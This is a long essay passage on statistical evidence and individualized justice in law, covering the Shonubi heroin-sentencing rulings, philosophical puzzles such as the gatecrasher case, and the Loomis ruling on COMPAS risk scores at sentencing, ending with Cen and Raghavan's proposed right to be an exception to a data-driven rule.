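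Weinstein had also appointed two experts, David Schum and Peter Tillers. They observed that simulating 100,000 couriers added no information to the data on 117 real ones. Schum spent three hours filling 103 balloons with powdered sugar and came to doubt that anyone could swallow that many on a first attempt.

Schum and Tillers also objected that Boyum's computer had picked each of the seven loads independently, so that heavy and light loads mostly canceled out. Eight of the 117 couriers had carried less than 200 grams, and one of those less than 100. If each courier always carried the same amount, loads would not cancel out, and the seven-trip total that prosecutors could be 99 percent sure of would fall from 2,090 grams to between 700 and 1,400.

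The sentencing bracket that included 2,090 grams ran from 1,000 to 3,000 grams, so Weinstein did not need an estimate that high. Shonubi would be in the bracket if he had carried 572.6 grams in total on the first seven trips, or about 82 grams a trip. All but one of the 117 couriers had carried more than 100 grams. Even when Schum and Tillers assumed that Shonubi had begun with 42 grams, the smallest load in the data, and had improved slowly, they got 1,479 grams for the eight trips. A drug enforcement agent testified that a trafficker would lose money on a load below about 106 to 125 grams and would not rehire a courier who could not swallow close to 200 grams.

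Weinstein therefore found that Shonubi had smuggled between 1,000 and 3,000 grams. With the two extra levels for perjury, this gave the same sentencing range as before, and he again imposed 151 months. He conceded that the statistics alone could not have met the prosecution's burden, but he thought they confirmed what the other evidence suggested.

### The demand for specific evidence

Weinstein tried to satisfy the appeals court by counting the customs files as "drug records" and the statisticians' evidence as "live testimony." In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Shonubi* (1997), Judge Jon Newman replied that the court had meant records of Shonubi's own drug dealing and testimony about it. Specific evidence could be circumstantial, so a courier's ledger would have been enough, but the customs files showed only what 117 other people had done.

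Weinstein had also pointed out that the chemist extrapolated from four balloons to 103. Newman answered that the four balloons were evidence of what Shonubi himself had done, and that the chemist's estimate concerned the crime the jury had convicted him of. He wanted stricter proof for the other trips because the federal guidelines punished uncharged drug crimes as severely as proven ones, so a judge who had doubts about an uncharged crime could not give it less weight. Newman did not rule out statistics as a supplement to specific evidence, but he did not give the prosecutors another chance to find such evidence because they had already had two.

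In 1997 Weinstein sentenced Shonubi for the last trip alone.

| Sentencing | Heroin counted | Basis | Range in months | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 3,419.2 g | Last load multiplied by eight | 151–188 | 151 months |
| 1995 | 1,000–3,000 g | Other couriers' loads and other evidence | 151–188 | 151 months |
| 1997 | 427.4 g | Last load only | 97–121 | 97 months |

In *United States v. Shonubi* (1997), the district judge called the outcome "compassionate, just and sensible" because he thought the drug sentencing guidelines were far too harsh. But he called the rule that produced it a "retrogressive step" toward the days when courts excluded whole categories of useful evidence.

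He had a point, since both courts agreed that Shonubi had smuggled heroin on the first seven trips, yet the final sentence counted those trips as zero grams, which nobody believed. If the aim had been the most accurate estimate, the appeals court should have accepted Weinstein's. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account of treating people as individuals, the court should also have accepted it, because the customs data were relevant and easy to get. Newman's worry about severity is a reason to demand a high probability, but it was already very probable that Shonubi had carried 82 grams a trip. The rule makes sense only if the evidence lacked something other than probability.

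### The gatecrasher puzzle

In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a case that isolates the problem. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid and the rest climbed the fence. There were no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed. The organizer picks a spectator at random and sues him for the price of admission.

There is a 501 in 1,000 chance that this spectator did not pay. In a civil case the organizer only has to show that his claim is more likely true than not, so he should win. He should also win against each of the other 999 spectators, and would then collect a second payment from the 499 who had paid.

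Most people find this unacceptable, and would still object if the probability were much higher than 50.1 percent. In another version, guards know that 999 of 1,000 prisoners in a yard joined a riot, but they can't tell which one stayed out. If a prosecutor charged all 1,000 and won, 99.9 percent of the convictions would be correct, which is probably better than ordinary trials do. But the innocent prisoner would be convicted because of what the other 999 did.

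### Thomson's causal link

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) tries to identify what is missing in such cases. In her main example, a weaving taxi forces Mrs. Smith off the road at night. She can't see its color, but six of every ten cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. In another example, Tice and Simonson separately fire at a man they both hate. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson five, and a single pellet kills him. There is a 95 percent chance that the pellet was Tice's, but Thomson thinks we should still be uncomfortable about convicting Tice of murder rather than attempted murder.

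She suggests that people are looking for evidence causally connected to the act. If the cab was red, that would explain why a witness says it looked red. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers earlier that evening would help explain why one of them drove badly. If a drunk driver crashed a red cab four blocks farther on, that would also count, because his drunkenness would explain both crashes. But Red Cab's share of the town's taxis neither caused the accident nor resulted from it.

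Courts rightly rely on DNA evidence, which is statistical, so it would be wrong to exclude statistics altogether. Thomson's view allows this evidence because, if a man left blood at the scene, that explains why his DNA matches it. But a court needs a high probability as well as a causal link, and it needs statistics to judge how much the match proves. Suppose one person in a million has the same profile, and 10 million other people could have left the blood. About ten of them will also match, so without other evidence the chance that it was this man is only about one in 11. Thomson also accepts that numbers can be individualized evidence in her sense. If an employer's workforce is far whiter than the town, an intention to discriminate could explain both that figure and the employer's refusal to hire a particular black applicant.

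Her account fits the 1997 ruling better than the 1993 one. The other couriers' loads had no causal link to Shonubi's unless the same traffickers supplied them all, which nobody showed. But the amount he could swallow would help explain both his December load and his earlier ones. Multiplying the December load by eight probably gave too high a total, but by her test it relied on individualized evidence, and the Second Circuit still rejected it in 1993.

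It is also unclear why a causal link should matter so much. Thomson concedes that an eyewitness can be less reliable than a good statistic, but values the link for another reason. According to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, she thinks it provides a kind of guarantee that a correct verdict is not just luck. That explains why we would admire the court's reasoning more, but the 499 people who paid at the rodeo have the more practical complaint that they could be held liable for not paying.

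### Sensitivity and incentives

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two cases with equal odds. In one, an eyewitness who is right 70 percent of the time says that a Blue Bus Company bus caused an accident. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70 percent of the local buses. Courts will usually hold the company liable only in the first case.

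The authors find the same pattern outside the law. Suppose someone holds a lottery ticket with a one in a million chance of winning. Before she hears the result, she does not know that she has lost, however confident she is. Now suppose she checks a different ticket against the results in a newspaper and sees that it lost. Even if the chance that it actually won is also one in a million, we would say that she knows it lost. The difference is that the newspaper would probably have printed her numbers if she had won. The authors call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false.

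Beliefs about Shonubi based on the customs data are not sensitive. If he had carried only 50 grams on each earlier trip, the files on the other 117 couriers would have been the same, and Boyum would still have calculated 99 percent. A belief based on a DNA match is sensitive, because the suspect's profile would probably not have matched if someone else had left the blood.

The gatecrasher puzzle causes some trouble for this test. With exactly 499 payers, the evidence happens to be sensitive, because if the spectator had paid, there would have been 500 payers, the chance that he had cheated would have been exactly 50 percent, and the organizer would have lost. With 400 payers, the evidence is not sensitive, because one more payer would lower the chance only from 60 to 59.9 percent. But it seems no fairer to sue the spectator in the first case than in the second.

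Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake, because a court that did would have to accept more wrong verdicts so that its correct ones could count as knowledge. They later discussed this preference for knowledge over accuracy as "knowledge-fetishism" in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*. They distrust statistics because of incentives. The law is supposed to give people a reason to behave well, and it can't do so if the evidence against them will be the same whatever they do.

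Suppose a seat at the rodeo costs $20, and the organizer sues everyone who attended and recovers $20 from each. People who bought tickets have then paid $40 and people who climbed the fence have paid $20, so climbing still saves $20. A photograph of people climbing the fence would change that, because only the climbers would risk having to pay. Likewise, if judges assumed that every courier carried 432 grams a trip, a courier couldn't shorten his sentence by carrying less each time, though he could by making fewer trips, since prosecutors had to prove the number of trips from his own records.

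However, if courts refuse the statistic and there is no photograph, the payers lose $20 and the climbers lose nothing, so climbing still saves $20. The argument therefore shows that using the statistic fails to deter cheating, not that it encourages cheating. The best argument for refusing the statistic is that the organizer then has a reason to print tickets.

In the bus case, the argument supports using the statistic. Suppose there are 100 accidents without witnesses, and Blue Bus causes 70 of them. Courts make 30 mistakes if they always hold the company liable and 70 if they never do, in which case none of the injured people receives anything. Always holding the company liable also gives it more reason to drive safely, because it saves money on every accident its drivers avoid.

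Weinstein had dealt with a real version of this problem in lawsuits over Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam. When a product may have made thousands of people ill, it can be impossible to prove what caused any one person's illness. He thought statistics should be enough in such cases, because otherwise a company that had almost certainly injured thousands could escape liability.

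A focus on incentives also leaves out what a court owes the defendant. If couriers did not know how judges estimated their loads, the method could not affect how much they carried, but Shonubi could still complain about it.

### Jorgensen and the burdens of enforcement

Jorgensen's explanation does concern the defendant. She thinks the right to be treated as an individual is a claim to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of public law. Some people's crimes do not weaken the claim of others in the same group against extra burdens. At the rodeo, the 499 people who paid would have to pay again because others climbed the fence, and they could have avoided this only by staying home.

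This is why she insists that people know which features count against them and be able to avoid them. If using a feature still imposes burdens they can't avoid, the benefits to those same people, not just to society, must outweigh the burdens.

Shonubi is less sympathetic than the payers because he could have stayed out of the group by not smuggling heroin, although he did not choose to be Nigerian, and the data covered only Nigerians. But once he was in the group, other people's crimes affected his punishment. If the other couriers had all carried twice as much, Boyum's estimate for him would have doubled, even though he had done nothing different. I think this best explains what was wrong with the prosecutors' method. This objection applies less to Weinstein, who used the data mainly to check a conclusion he had reached on other grounds.

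Jorgensen's account, unlike the other two, also raises the question of whether DNA searches distribute the risk of a false match fairly. When the police search a database, only people whose profiles are in it run that risk. If most of them are there because of earlier arrests, and the police arrest some groups more readily than others, the risk is unfairly distributed even though the match is good evidence.

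The most serious objection is that rejecting good statistics leads to more wrong verdicts, which also burden people. Jorgensen argues that a general reduction in crime can't compensate a particular person for losing protection against the state. But the people injured by Blue Bus are also particular people, and a court that rejects the company's 70 percent share as proof leaves them with the cost of their injuries. Her argument is stronger when the state is punishing someone, since no particular person was worse off because Shonubi served 97 months instead of 151.

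So accuracy is not enough to justify punishment for a past act. Even if 99.9 percent of convictions are correct, the prisoner who stayed out of the riot has a fair complaint, because he obeyed the law and was punished anyway. Accuracy should count for much more when a court is only deciding who should bear a loss that has already happened, because someone will bear it whichever way the court rules.

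### Predicting what has not happened yet

A parole board can't ask for the kind of evidence Newman wanted, because a crime that nobody has committed leaves no records or witnesses. Some of Thomson's causal links are still possible. If Nora Pike had threatened someone or bought a gun, that could lead to a crime. A drinking problem might both explain an old offense and cause a new one. A board could insist on facts of this kind, but it would still need to know how often threats lead to violence, and it can learn that only from other people's cases.

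Mistakes are also harder to correct. A rodeo spectator might have a friend who saw him pay, but Pike can't produce a witness to what she will not do. If the board keeps her in prison, she can't show that she would have followed the rules of her parole. On the other hand, the board isn't accusing her of anything, and a 34 percent risk can correctly describe what it knows about her even if she would never have broken the rules. If the board is being unfair, it is because it holds her on the basis of that risk.

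Duff and the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom Jorgensen also quotes, argue that detaining a person on a prediction is unfair however good the prediction is. Dworkin wrote in 1977 that detaining a person on an actuarial prediction is unjust because it "denies his claim to equal respect as an individual." Duff argues that the state must treat a man as someone who decides for himself what to do, so it may not call him dangerous until his own crimes have shown that he is, even if an observer would think him very likely to offend. More data would not remove this objection, because the man can still choose to obey the law and detention takes that choice away.

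Quarantine is a counterexample to the claim that detaining people on a prediction always denies them equal respect. Suppose ten of the 200 passengers on a plane caught a deadly disease, and no test can yet identify them. Health officials may hold all 200 for two weeks, although each has only a 5 percent chance of being infected and none has done anything wrong. Few people would call this disrespectful.

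Dworkin and Duff could reply that quarantine is based on predicting an infection rather than a choice. An infected passenger can pass on the disease however good his intentions are. This difference is real but doesn't fully answer the objection, because a careful passenger could promise to stay at home and officials might still refuse to trust him. Quarantine is also short, carries no blame and need not be unpleasant. If it is acceptable for those reasons, a state that detains people as dangerous should at least hold them in similar conditions, which prisons do not provide.

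Bail is a harder case for them because it does involve predicting choices. Judges jail people who have not been convicted because they might flee or commit a crime before trial. In United States v. Salerno (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that allows this for dangerous defendants after a hearing, because it considered the detention regulation rather than punishment. Anyone who accepts Duff's argument must either reject much of this practice or say that the conduct behind the arrest already counts against the defendant. The second answer is risky because the trial is supposed to establish whether that conduct occurred.

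Jorgensen doubts that prediction is disrespectful in itself, but she objects to harming a person because of a belief that could easily change. She thinks the belief must be resilient, meaning that new information is unlikely to bring it below the level needed to justify the harm, and that statistics alone can't make it resilient. If the board learned about the job waiting for Pike, for example, 34 percent might no longer be a sensible estimate. But a few questions can also discredit an eyewitness's story, so her objection is a reason to look for more evidence of any kind.

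She also notes that a personal hearing would not make cash bail fair. Bail is typically about $10,000, and people who stay in jail because they can't pay it have a median income of $15,109 a year. A judge could study each defendant's life closely and still place the heaviest burden on the poorest.

The argument from respect is strongest for people who have not been convicted. It is weaker for Pike, because the board would be holding her within a ten-year sentence she received for her own crime. Shonubi's extra 54 months, however, depended on the weight of heroin from trips for which no jury had convicted him.

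## A recidivism score at sentencing: State v. Loomis

When Eric Loomis was sentenced in Wisconsin in 2013, the judge had a risk score based on other people's records. The score estimated what Loomis would do next, whereas the judge in Charles Shonubi's case had used other couriers' records to estimate what Shonubi had already done. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that the judge could consider Loomis's score but could not let it determine the sentence.

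### The charges, the score and the sentence

According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five crimes, including recklessly endangering safety and illegally possessing a gun. Loomis said he had only driven the car after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges on terms that let the judge consider them at sentencing.

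The judge received a background report with results from COMPAS attached. The company Northpointe designed this tool to help corrections staff decide where to place offenders, how closely to supervise them and what treatment to offer. It uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from one to ten, for pretrial risk, the risk of any new crime and the risk of a violent one. Loomis scored high on all three. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor asked the judge to use them.

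Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation. He cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his history under supervision and the risk tools, which he said suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend." He imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years. He also believed the prosecutors' account of the shooting and treated it as a reason for a harsher sentence. As in Shonubi's case, the judge considered conduct that had not led to a conviction.

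### Loomis's three arguments

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the court's use of the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure.

Loomis first objected to the secrecy of COMPAS, because Northpointe treats the way it weighs its inputs as a trade secret. He relied on Gardner v. Florida (1977), in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that rested partly on a report the defense had not seen. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley replied for the Wisconsin court that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers it listed, including the answer that he had 12 earlier arrests.

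That would have let him correct a wrong number of arrests, but not argue that the formula gave arrests too much weight. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The justices repeatedly asked the lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers, but they had refused a brief from Northpointe. Justice Shirley Abrahamson thought the refusal was a mistake, because the court "needed all the help it could get."

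Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. Bradley replied that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both. The US Supreme Court had rejected a similar defense based on accurate group averages in Manhart, but it was applying an employment law. Loomis did not make an equal protection claim, which might have had a better chance. That kind of claim had defeated an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at a younger age than men.

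The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought being male raised his score, while the state said COMPAS compared each man only with other men. If men's answers tend to indicate higher risk than women's, that comparison would have lowered his score, because he would have ranked higher in a group that included women. The court upheld the use of sex without knowing whether it had raised or lowered his score.

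Loomis's remaining argument was that he had a right to an individualized sentence, but his sentence was based on group data. Bradley accepted much of this. Northpointe's guide says that risk assessment predicts the behavior of groups, not individuals, and she agreed that a score can identify a high-risk group but not a particular high-risk person. She wrote that a sentence determined by the score would have raised due process problems. But she thought that a judge who considers the score along with other facts has more complete information, and so can better fit the sentence to the individual. Lippert-Rasmussen's account of treating people as individuals supports her.

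### What the court allowed

Under the ruling, a judge may use a score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and to set the conditions of supervision. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Bradley explained that sentences have several purposes. A forecast of new crimes may help a judge protect the public, but it does not show how much punishment someone deserves for the crime they committed.

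Reports that include COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings to the judge that the weights are secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The judge also learns from the warnings that nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population and that Northpointe had not developed it for sentencing.

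These limits are hard to apply together. When a judge is choosing between probation and prison, the decision depends in large part on whether the defendant can live safely in the community. Horne mentioned the score while ruling out probation, which looks like the use the court prohibited. The court found no violation because Horne later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score, a statement Loomis had no way to test.

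Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by saying judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes a decision, and when it does, the judge has relied on it at least a little. Suppose the other evidence would justify anything from four to six years, and a high score moves the judge from five to six. The other evidence independently supports six years, as the court requires, but the defendant serves the sixth year because of the score.

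The warnings may not help much. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), pointed out that the warnings do not indicate how strong the criticisms are, so judges cannot know how far to discount a score. It also cited research on anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have already seen, even if it is weak evidence.

### Later rulings

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017, according to Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing*. State courts have mostly let judges keep using risk scores at sentencing, often without deciding whether the practice is constitutional. In December 2018, the Iowa Supreme Court declined to rule on three challenges to that state's tool because the defendants had not properly objected at sentencing, according to the American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at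 Sentencing* (2018). The Iowa Court of Appeals (2021) rejected another challenge for the same reason and added that state law allows judges to consider risk tools as "pertinent information."

Demetrias Martin, whom the Iowa tool rated as high risk, made a narrower argument. The Iowa Judicial Branch's *State of Iowa v. Demetrias Alan Martin* records his claim that the tool was not the "validated risk assessment" the statute calls for. He lost in 2024. According to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, the judge had acted within his discretion and Martin had been able to challenge the assessment.

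Defendants have had more success getting information. In State v. Walls (2017), a Kansas appeals court held that a man had a right to see the full results of the risk assessment a judge had used to set the terms of his probation. In New York, eight people serving life sentences for homicides they committed as minors are suing the parole board. Their law firm, Cravath, says the board does not base its decisions on "demonstrated maturity and rehabilitation." The board uses COMPAS, and in 2021 the court ordered Northpointe to let the prisoners' expert examine data and models behind the scores. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case, *Flores v. Stanford*, as ongoing in June 2026.

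In New York, a score can also protect a prisoner by limiting the parole board's discretion to keep him in prison. Under a 2017 regulation, if the board refuses to release someone despite favorable COMPAS scores, it must say which score it is departing from and give an individualized reason.

### What a score says about one man

A COMPAS score shows how someone ranks in a comparison group, not the probability that he will reoffend. A man who scores eight out of ten has a higher result than roughly 70 percent of that group. To find out how likely people with his score are to reoffend, someone has to track them over time and count how many do.

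In an invented example, Ray Dunn is waiting for a judge to sentence him. Researchers have followed 1,000 earlier offenders with his score for two years. Dunn has a job and is in drug treatment, so he belongs to all three of these groups:

| Group | People | Rearrests | Rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | ±3 points |
| Same score, employed | 300 | 60 | 20% | ±5 points |
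| Same score, employed, in drug treatment | 40 | 18 | 45% | ±15 points |

The last margin is wide because the group has only 40 people. At 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 40), or 15 percentage points, so the long-run rate for people like these could plausibly be from 30 to 60 percent.

Suppose the judge gives probation to anyone whose risk is below 30 percent. Dunn goes to prison if the judge uses the first or third row and gets probation if the judge uses the second. The arithmetic is correct in each row, and Dunn belongs to all three groups. This is the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the figures alone do not determine which rate to use.

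The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. That would rule out a group of three people, but it is less clear whether it rules out a group of 40. If the judge finds 40 too few, she might go back to the 20 percent rate for everyone with a job. But 260 of those 300 people were not in treatment, and only 42 of the 260, or 16 percent, were rearrested. The gap between 16 and 45 percent is unlikely to be due to chance. So the judge has good reason to think that the 20 percent rate is too low for Dunn, even though she can't say exactly what the right figure is.

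She could ask why he is in treatment. The rate is probably high because people in treatment usually have a drug problem, which most of the other workers may not have, rather than because treatment makes people commit crimes. If Dunn enrolled only because his employer requires it of everyone, the 45 percent rate would be a poor guide to his future. A hearing could reveal this, but the table has no row for people whose employers sent them to treatment. If researchers found three such people and one had been rearrested, the rate would be 33 percent, with a plausible range of about 6 to 79 percent.

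Statisticians usually avoid such tiny groups by fitting a model to everyone's data. A simple model might assume that having a job changes the odds of rearrest by the same factor whether or not a person is in treatment. It would give Dunn a single figure based on all 1,000 people. But a different assumption would give a different figure, so someone still has to choose an assumption, and the company behind COMPAS does so in private.

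Standard tests of accuracy don't remove the problem. A study of COMPAS in California gave its general recidivism scale a value of 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a 70 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would give 50 percent. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, a review of 50 studies of similar tools, found that 41 reported only this kind of measure. A tool can rank people well and still overstate everyone's risk. Even if all three of Dunn's rates were correct for their groups, the judge would still have to decide which one to act on.

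### Applying a group's rate to one person

In 2007, the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke used data from tools that predict violence to argue that group rates are useless for individuals, whichever group one chooses. On one tool, 41 of the 116 offenders in the middle category (35 percent) had committed another violent act. The 95 percent interval for the group ran from 27 to 44 percent. For an individual in the group, they calculated an interval from 3 to 91 percent, and they called results this imprecise "virtually meaningless." In *Authors' reply* (2007), they defended their concern by noting that such tools inform life-and-death decisions about individuals.

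Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, showed that the calculation was wrong. Hart and colleagues had computed the individual interval by entering a group size of one into the formula for a group while keeping the rate at 35 percent. But the observed rate in a sample of one person can only be 0 or 100 percent. The formula also can't measure a particular man's risk, because the data come entirely from other people.

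Imrey and Dawid distinguish an individualized risk, which is the rate in a group that resembles the person, from an individual risk, which would be his alone. They use two imaginary populations to explain why the usual data can't reveal individual risk. In one, every person has a 60 percent chance of reoffending. In the other, 60 percent of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If we draw two people at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. Every possible result has the same probability in both populations, however many people we draw, as long as we observe each person only once.

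To tell them apart, researchers would have to observe the same people repeatedly, as doctors can with migraines. They can't release a prisoner five times under the same conditions to see how often he commits a crime. So nobody can say how far Dunn's own risk differs from his group's, or put a margin of error on it. More data would only give a more precise figure for the group. With 100,000 offenders and a 13 percent rate, for example, the interval would run from 12.8 to 13.2 percent.

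Imrey and Dawid are clearly right about the statistics, but this does not make the score a fact about Dunn himself. Their argument means he can't reject the score for that reason and accept a psychologist's forecast instead, because the psychologist can't measure his individual risk either. Imrey and Dawid also think a tool can be useful without measuring individual risk. If courts release people from low-risk groups and hold people from high-risk ones, fewer crimes may occur, even though nobody can say which prisoners would have committed them.

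Other objections remain open. A tool may build past discrimination into its scores, work badly in a new place, or go out of date. Two tools may disagree about the same person. Society may also decide that some things matter more than accurate prediction.

### Youth as mitigation and as risk

A judge can't simply add a risk score to the other reasons for a sentence, because the two can treat the same fact, such as age, in opposite ways. The US Supreme Court treated youth as a reason for leniency in Miller v. Alabama, but risk tools count it against a defendant because young people are rearrested more often. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offense.

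In 2018 the law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin estimated that age accounts for about 60 percent of the COMPAS violence score. A judge who sees "high risk of violence" may take it as a description of a young man's character when it mostly reflects his age. The judge might then count his youth both as a reason for leniency and, without realizing it, as a reason for severity. Stevenson and Slobogin argued that judges should at least be told how much of a score comes from age.

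A 19-year-old can be both less blameworthy than a 40-year-old and more likely to commit another crime soon, because blame concerns the past crime and risk concerns the future. These judgments conflict when a court has to set a single prison term based on both. People commit fewer crimes as they get older, so a high predicted risk over the next two years is a poor reason to hold a 19-year-old until he is 34.

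Judges seem to feel this conflict. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which gives judges risk scores in many felony cases, and found that judges were systematically lenient toward young defendants despite their high scores. That leniency partly explained why the scores did not clearly reduce reoffending. It was a mistake if the only aim of sentencing is to prevent crime, but appropriate if young people deserve less punishment.

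### Slobogin's defense

Slobogin is nevertheless one of the main defenders of risk tools. In *Just Algorithms* (2021), he argues that they could help the United States imprison far fewer people. Judges and parole boards already try to predict who is dangerous, and without a tool they do it by intuition, which is usually less accurate and much harder to check. A judge who is afraid of releasing the wrong person may imprison many who pose little danger. A low score gives her a publicly defensible reason to release them.

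He defends a tool only if it predicts the outcome that matters under the law, researchers have tested it on people like the defendant, and its use is fair. A score for any rearrest within two years, for instance, gives little information about whether a defendant will commit a serious violent crime.

Critics doubt that courts will use the scores mainly to release people. The law professor Sonja Starr also objects to the inputs, arguing in a 2014 article that sentencing people by their demographic and economic circumstances is discrimination, even when the statistics are sound. Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, warned the same year that using education, income or neighborhood at sentencing could undermine "individualized justice." Some COMPAS scales draw on a person's school grades, family background and difficulty in finding a well-paid job.

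Slobogin's reply that judges make predictions anyway is a good answer to anyone who assumes that intuition is fairer. It is a weaker answer to Starr, because a judge should not punish a man for being poor, whether by using a score or by intuition. Wisconsin's warnings don't solve this problem either. If bad school grades are not a legitimate reason to send someone to prison, a court should remove them from the score, because a judge who treats the score with caution still gives them some weight.

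## A proposed right to be an exception to a data-driven rule

Even if Northpointe removed every objectionable input from COMPAS, the score could still be wrong for Eric Loomis. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, criticize the Wisconsin court for treating the tool's accuracy as an answer to his challenge. Accuracy is an average, so knowing that a model is right about 90 percent of people doesn't tell us whether it is right about Loomis.

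Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan, computer scientists at MIT, propose a legal right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. Under this right, someone who uses a model to make a serious decision about a person may not presume that the model fits that person, however accurate it is. The decision-maker must first take care to rule out the possibility that the person is an exception, and must take more care the more harm the decision could do. A quick check may be enough when little is at stake. When the possible harm is great, the decision-maker should presume that the model does not fit, and impose the harm only with good reason to think it does.

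This moves the burden of proof. Loomis had to show what was wrong with a secret formula, but under the proposal the state would have had to show that the formula was good enough to use on him. Cen and Raghavan trace the idea to Woodson v. North Carolina and to dignity, meaning respect for what is particular about each person. They think dignity is too vague for a court to apply to software, so they ask about individualization, uncertainty and harm, which an engineer can also examine.

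### Four ways to become an exception

An exception, in their sense, is someone for whom the model works badly. These are not always people from groups that are rare in the data. Cen and Raghavan describe four causes:

- Sampling bias means that the data contain too few people of some kind. If a rare illness appears once in a hospital's records, a model fitted to the average patient will reflect almost nothing about it.
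- Limited capacity means that the model is too simple for the pattern. A table that adds two points for unemployment can't represent a risk that unemployment raises at 40 but not at 18.
- Distribution shift means that the people or conditions differ from those in the data. A tool built from American criminal cases would probably do badly in Britain, and the early Illinois parole tables predicted too many violations once rates had fallen.
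- Partial observability means that the inputs leave out a relevant fact. A computer science department that looks only at majors and grades may reject a history graduate who has since worked as a programmer.

Cen and Raghavan think that exceptions to a model need more protection than exceptions to human rules, partly because many institutions can use the same model. If five employers judge a good applicant independently, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting her, the chance that all five reject her is about 1 in 3,000. If all five use one model with the same error rate, the chance is 20 percent. A model's errors are also hard to anticipate, since adding a single record to the training data can sometimes change its predictions completely.

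### A violation without a mistake

An institution can violate the right to be an exception without making an error, which Cen and Raghavan show with an example similar to the following. A judge decides bail by tossing a coin and happens to jail a man who would have fled. The result was correct, but the man can still complain that a coin is no basis for jailing anyone. An institution can also respect the right and still make an error, because even a careful procedure gets some cases wrong.

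The distinction matters because a woman in jail can't prove that a prediction about her was wrong, but under the proposal she could challenge how the judge used the model.

Before using a model, an institution would have to assess the possible harm, justify how far the model takes account of the person, and show that the decision allows for the remaining uncertainty. If a human makes the final decision, the tool would have to report that uncertainty in a form the decision-maker can use. For later challenges, Cen and Raghavan borrow a three-stage procedure from employment discrimination law. The person would first show that the institution failed to meet one of these requirements. The institution could answer that doing better would have taken excessive resources or done disproportionate harm to others. The person could still win by identifying a better procedure without those drawbacks.

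Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something one could find out, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from what nobody can know yet. A parole board that has not heard about the job waiting for Nora Pike has epistemic uncertainty about her. Its uncertainty about whether her employer will still be in business in a year is closer to aleatoric.

Their most extreme example is an official deciding whether to confine a newborn for life because he might grow up to commit murder. Even if she had every existing fact about the child, making the decision as individualized as possible, confinement would be indefensible because so much of what will shape his conduct has not happened yet.

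### Adding inputs

Individualization is the vaguest of the three factors. Model individualization is any change that makes a model's output depend more on the particular person. There are at least six ways to attempt it. Developers could give the model more inputs, make it accurate within more groups, or check that it agrees with other good models. The institution could decline to use a prediction that is too uncertain, consider facts that the model has no input for, or refer the case to someone who can depart from the output.

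The most obvious way to make a prediction more individualized is to add inputs. A lender that knows an applicant's age, address and occupation can tailor its estimate more closely than one that knows only her age and address.

But each added input can leave fewer people to compare the person with. Adding Ray Dunn's job and drug treatment cut his comparison group from 1,000 people to 40 and widened the margin of error from 3 points to 15. Extra inputs reduce epistemic uncertainty by supplying relevant facts, but they also increase it by leaving less evidence about what those facts mean.

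No information about a person can rule out the chance that she will act differently from the people she resembles. In Cen and Raghavan's example of a college predicting how applicants will perform, a student may later find a tutor, make new friends or take a part-time job. Even if the college compares her with students more like her, they write, it still holds her responsible for the performance of "previous—albeit, increasingly similar—students." The college also has no results for students it rejected, so if it has always turned away applicants like her, its records can't show how those applicants would have done.

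### Accuracy within many groups

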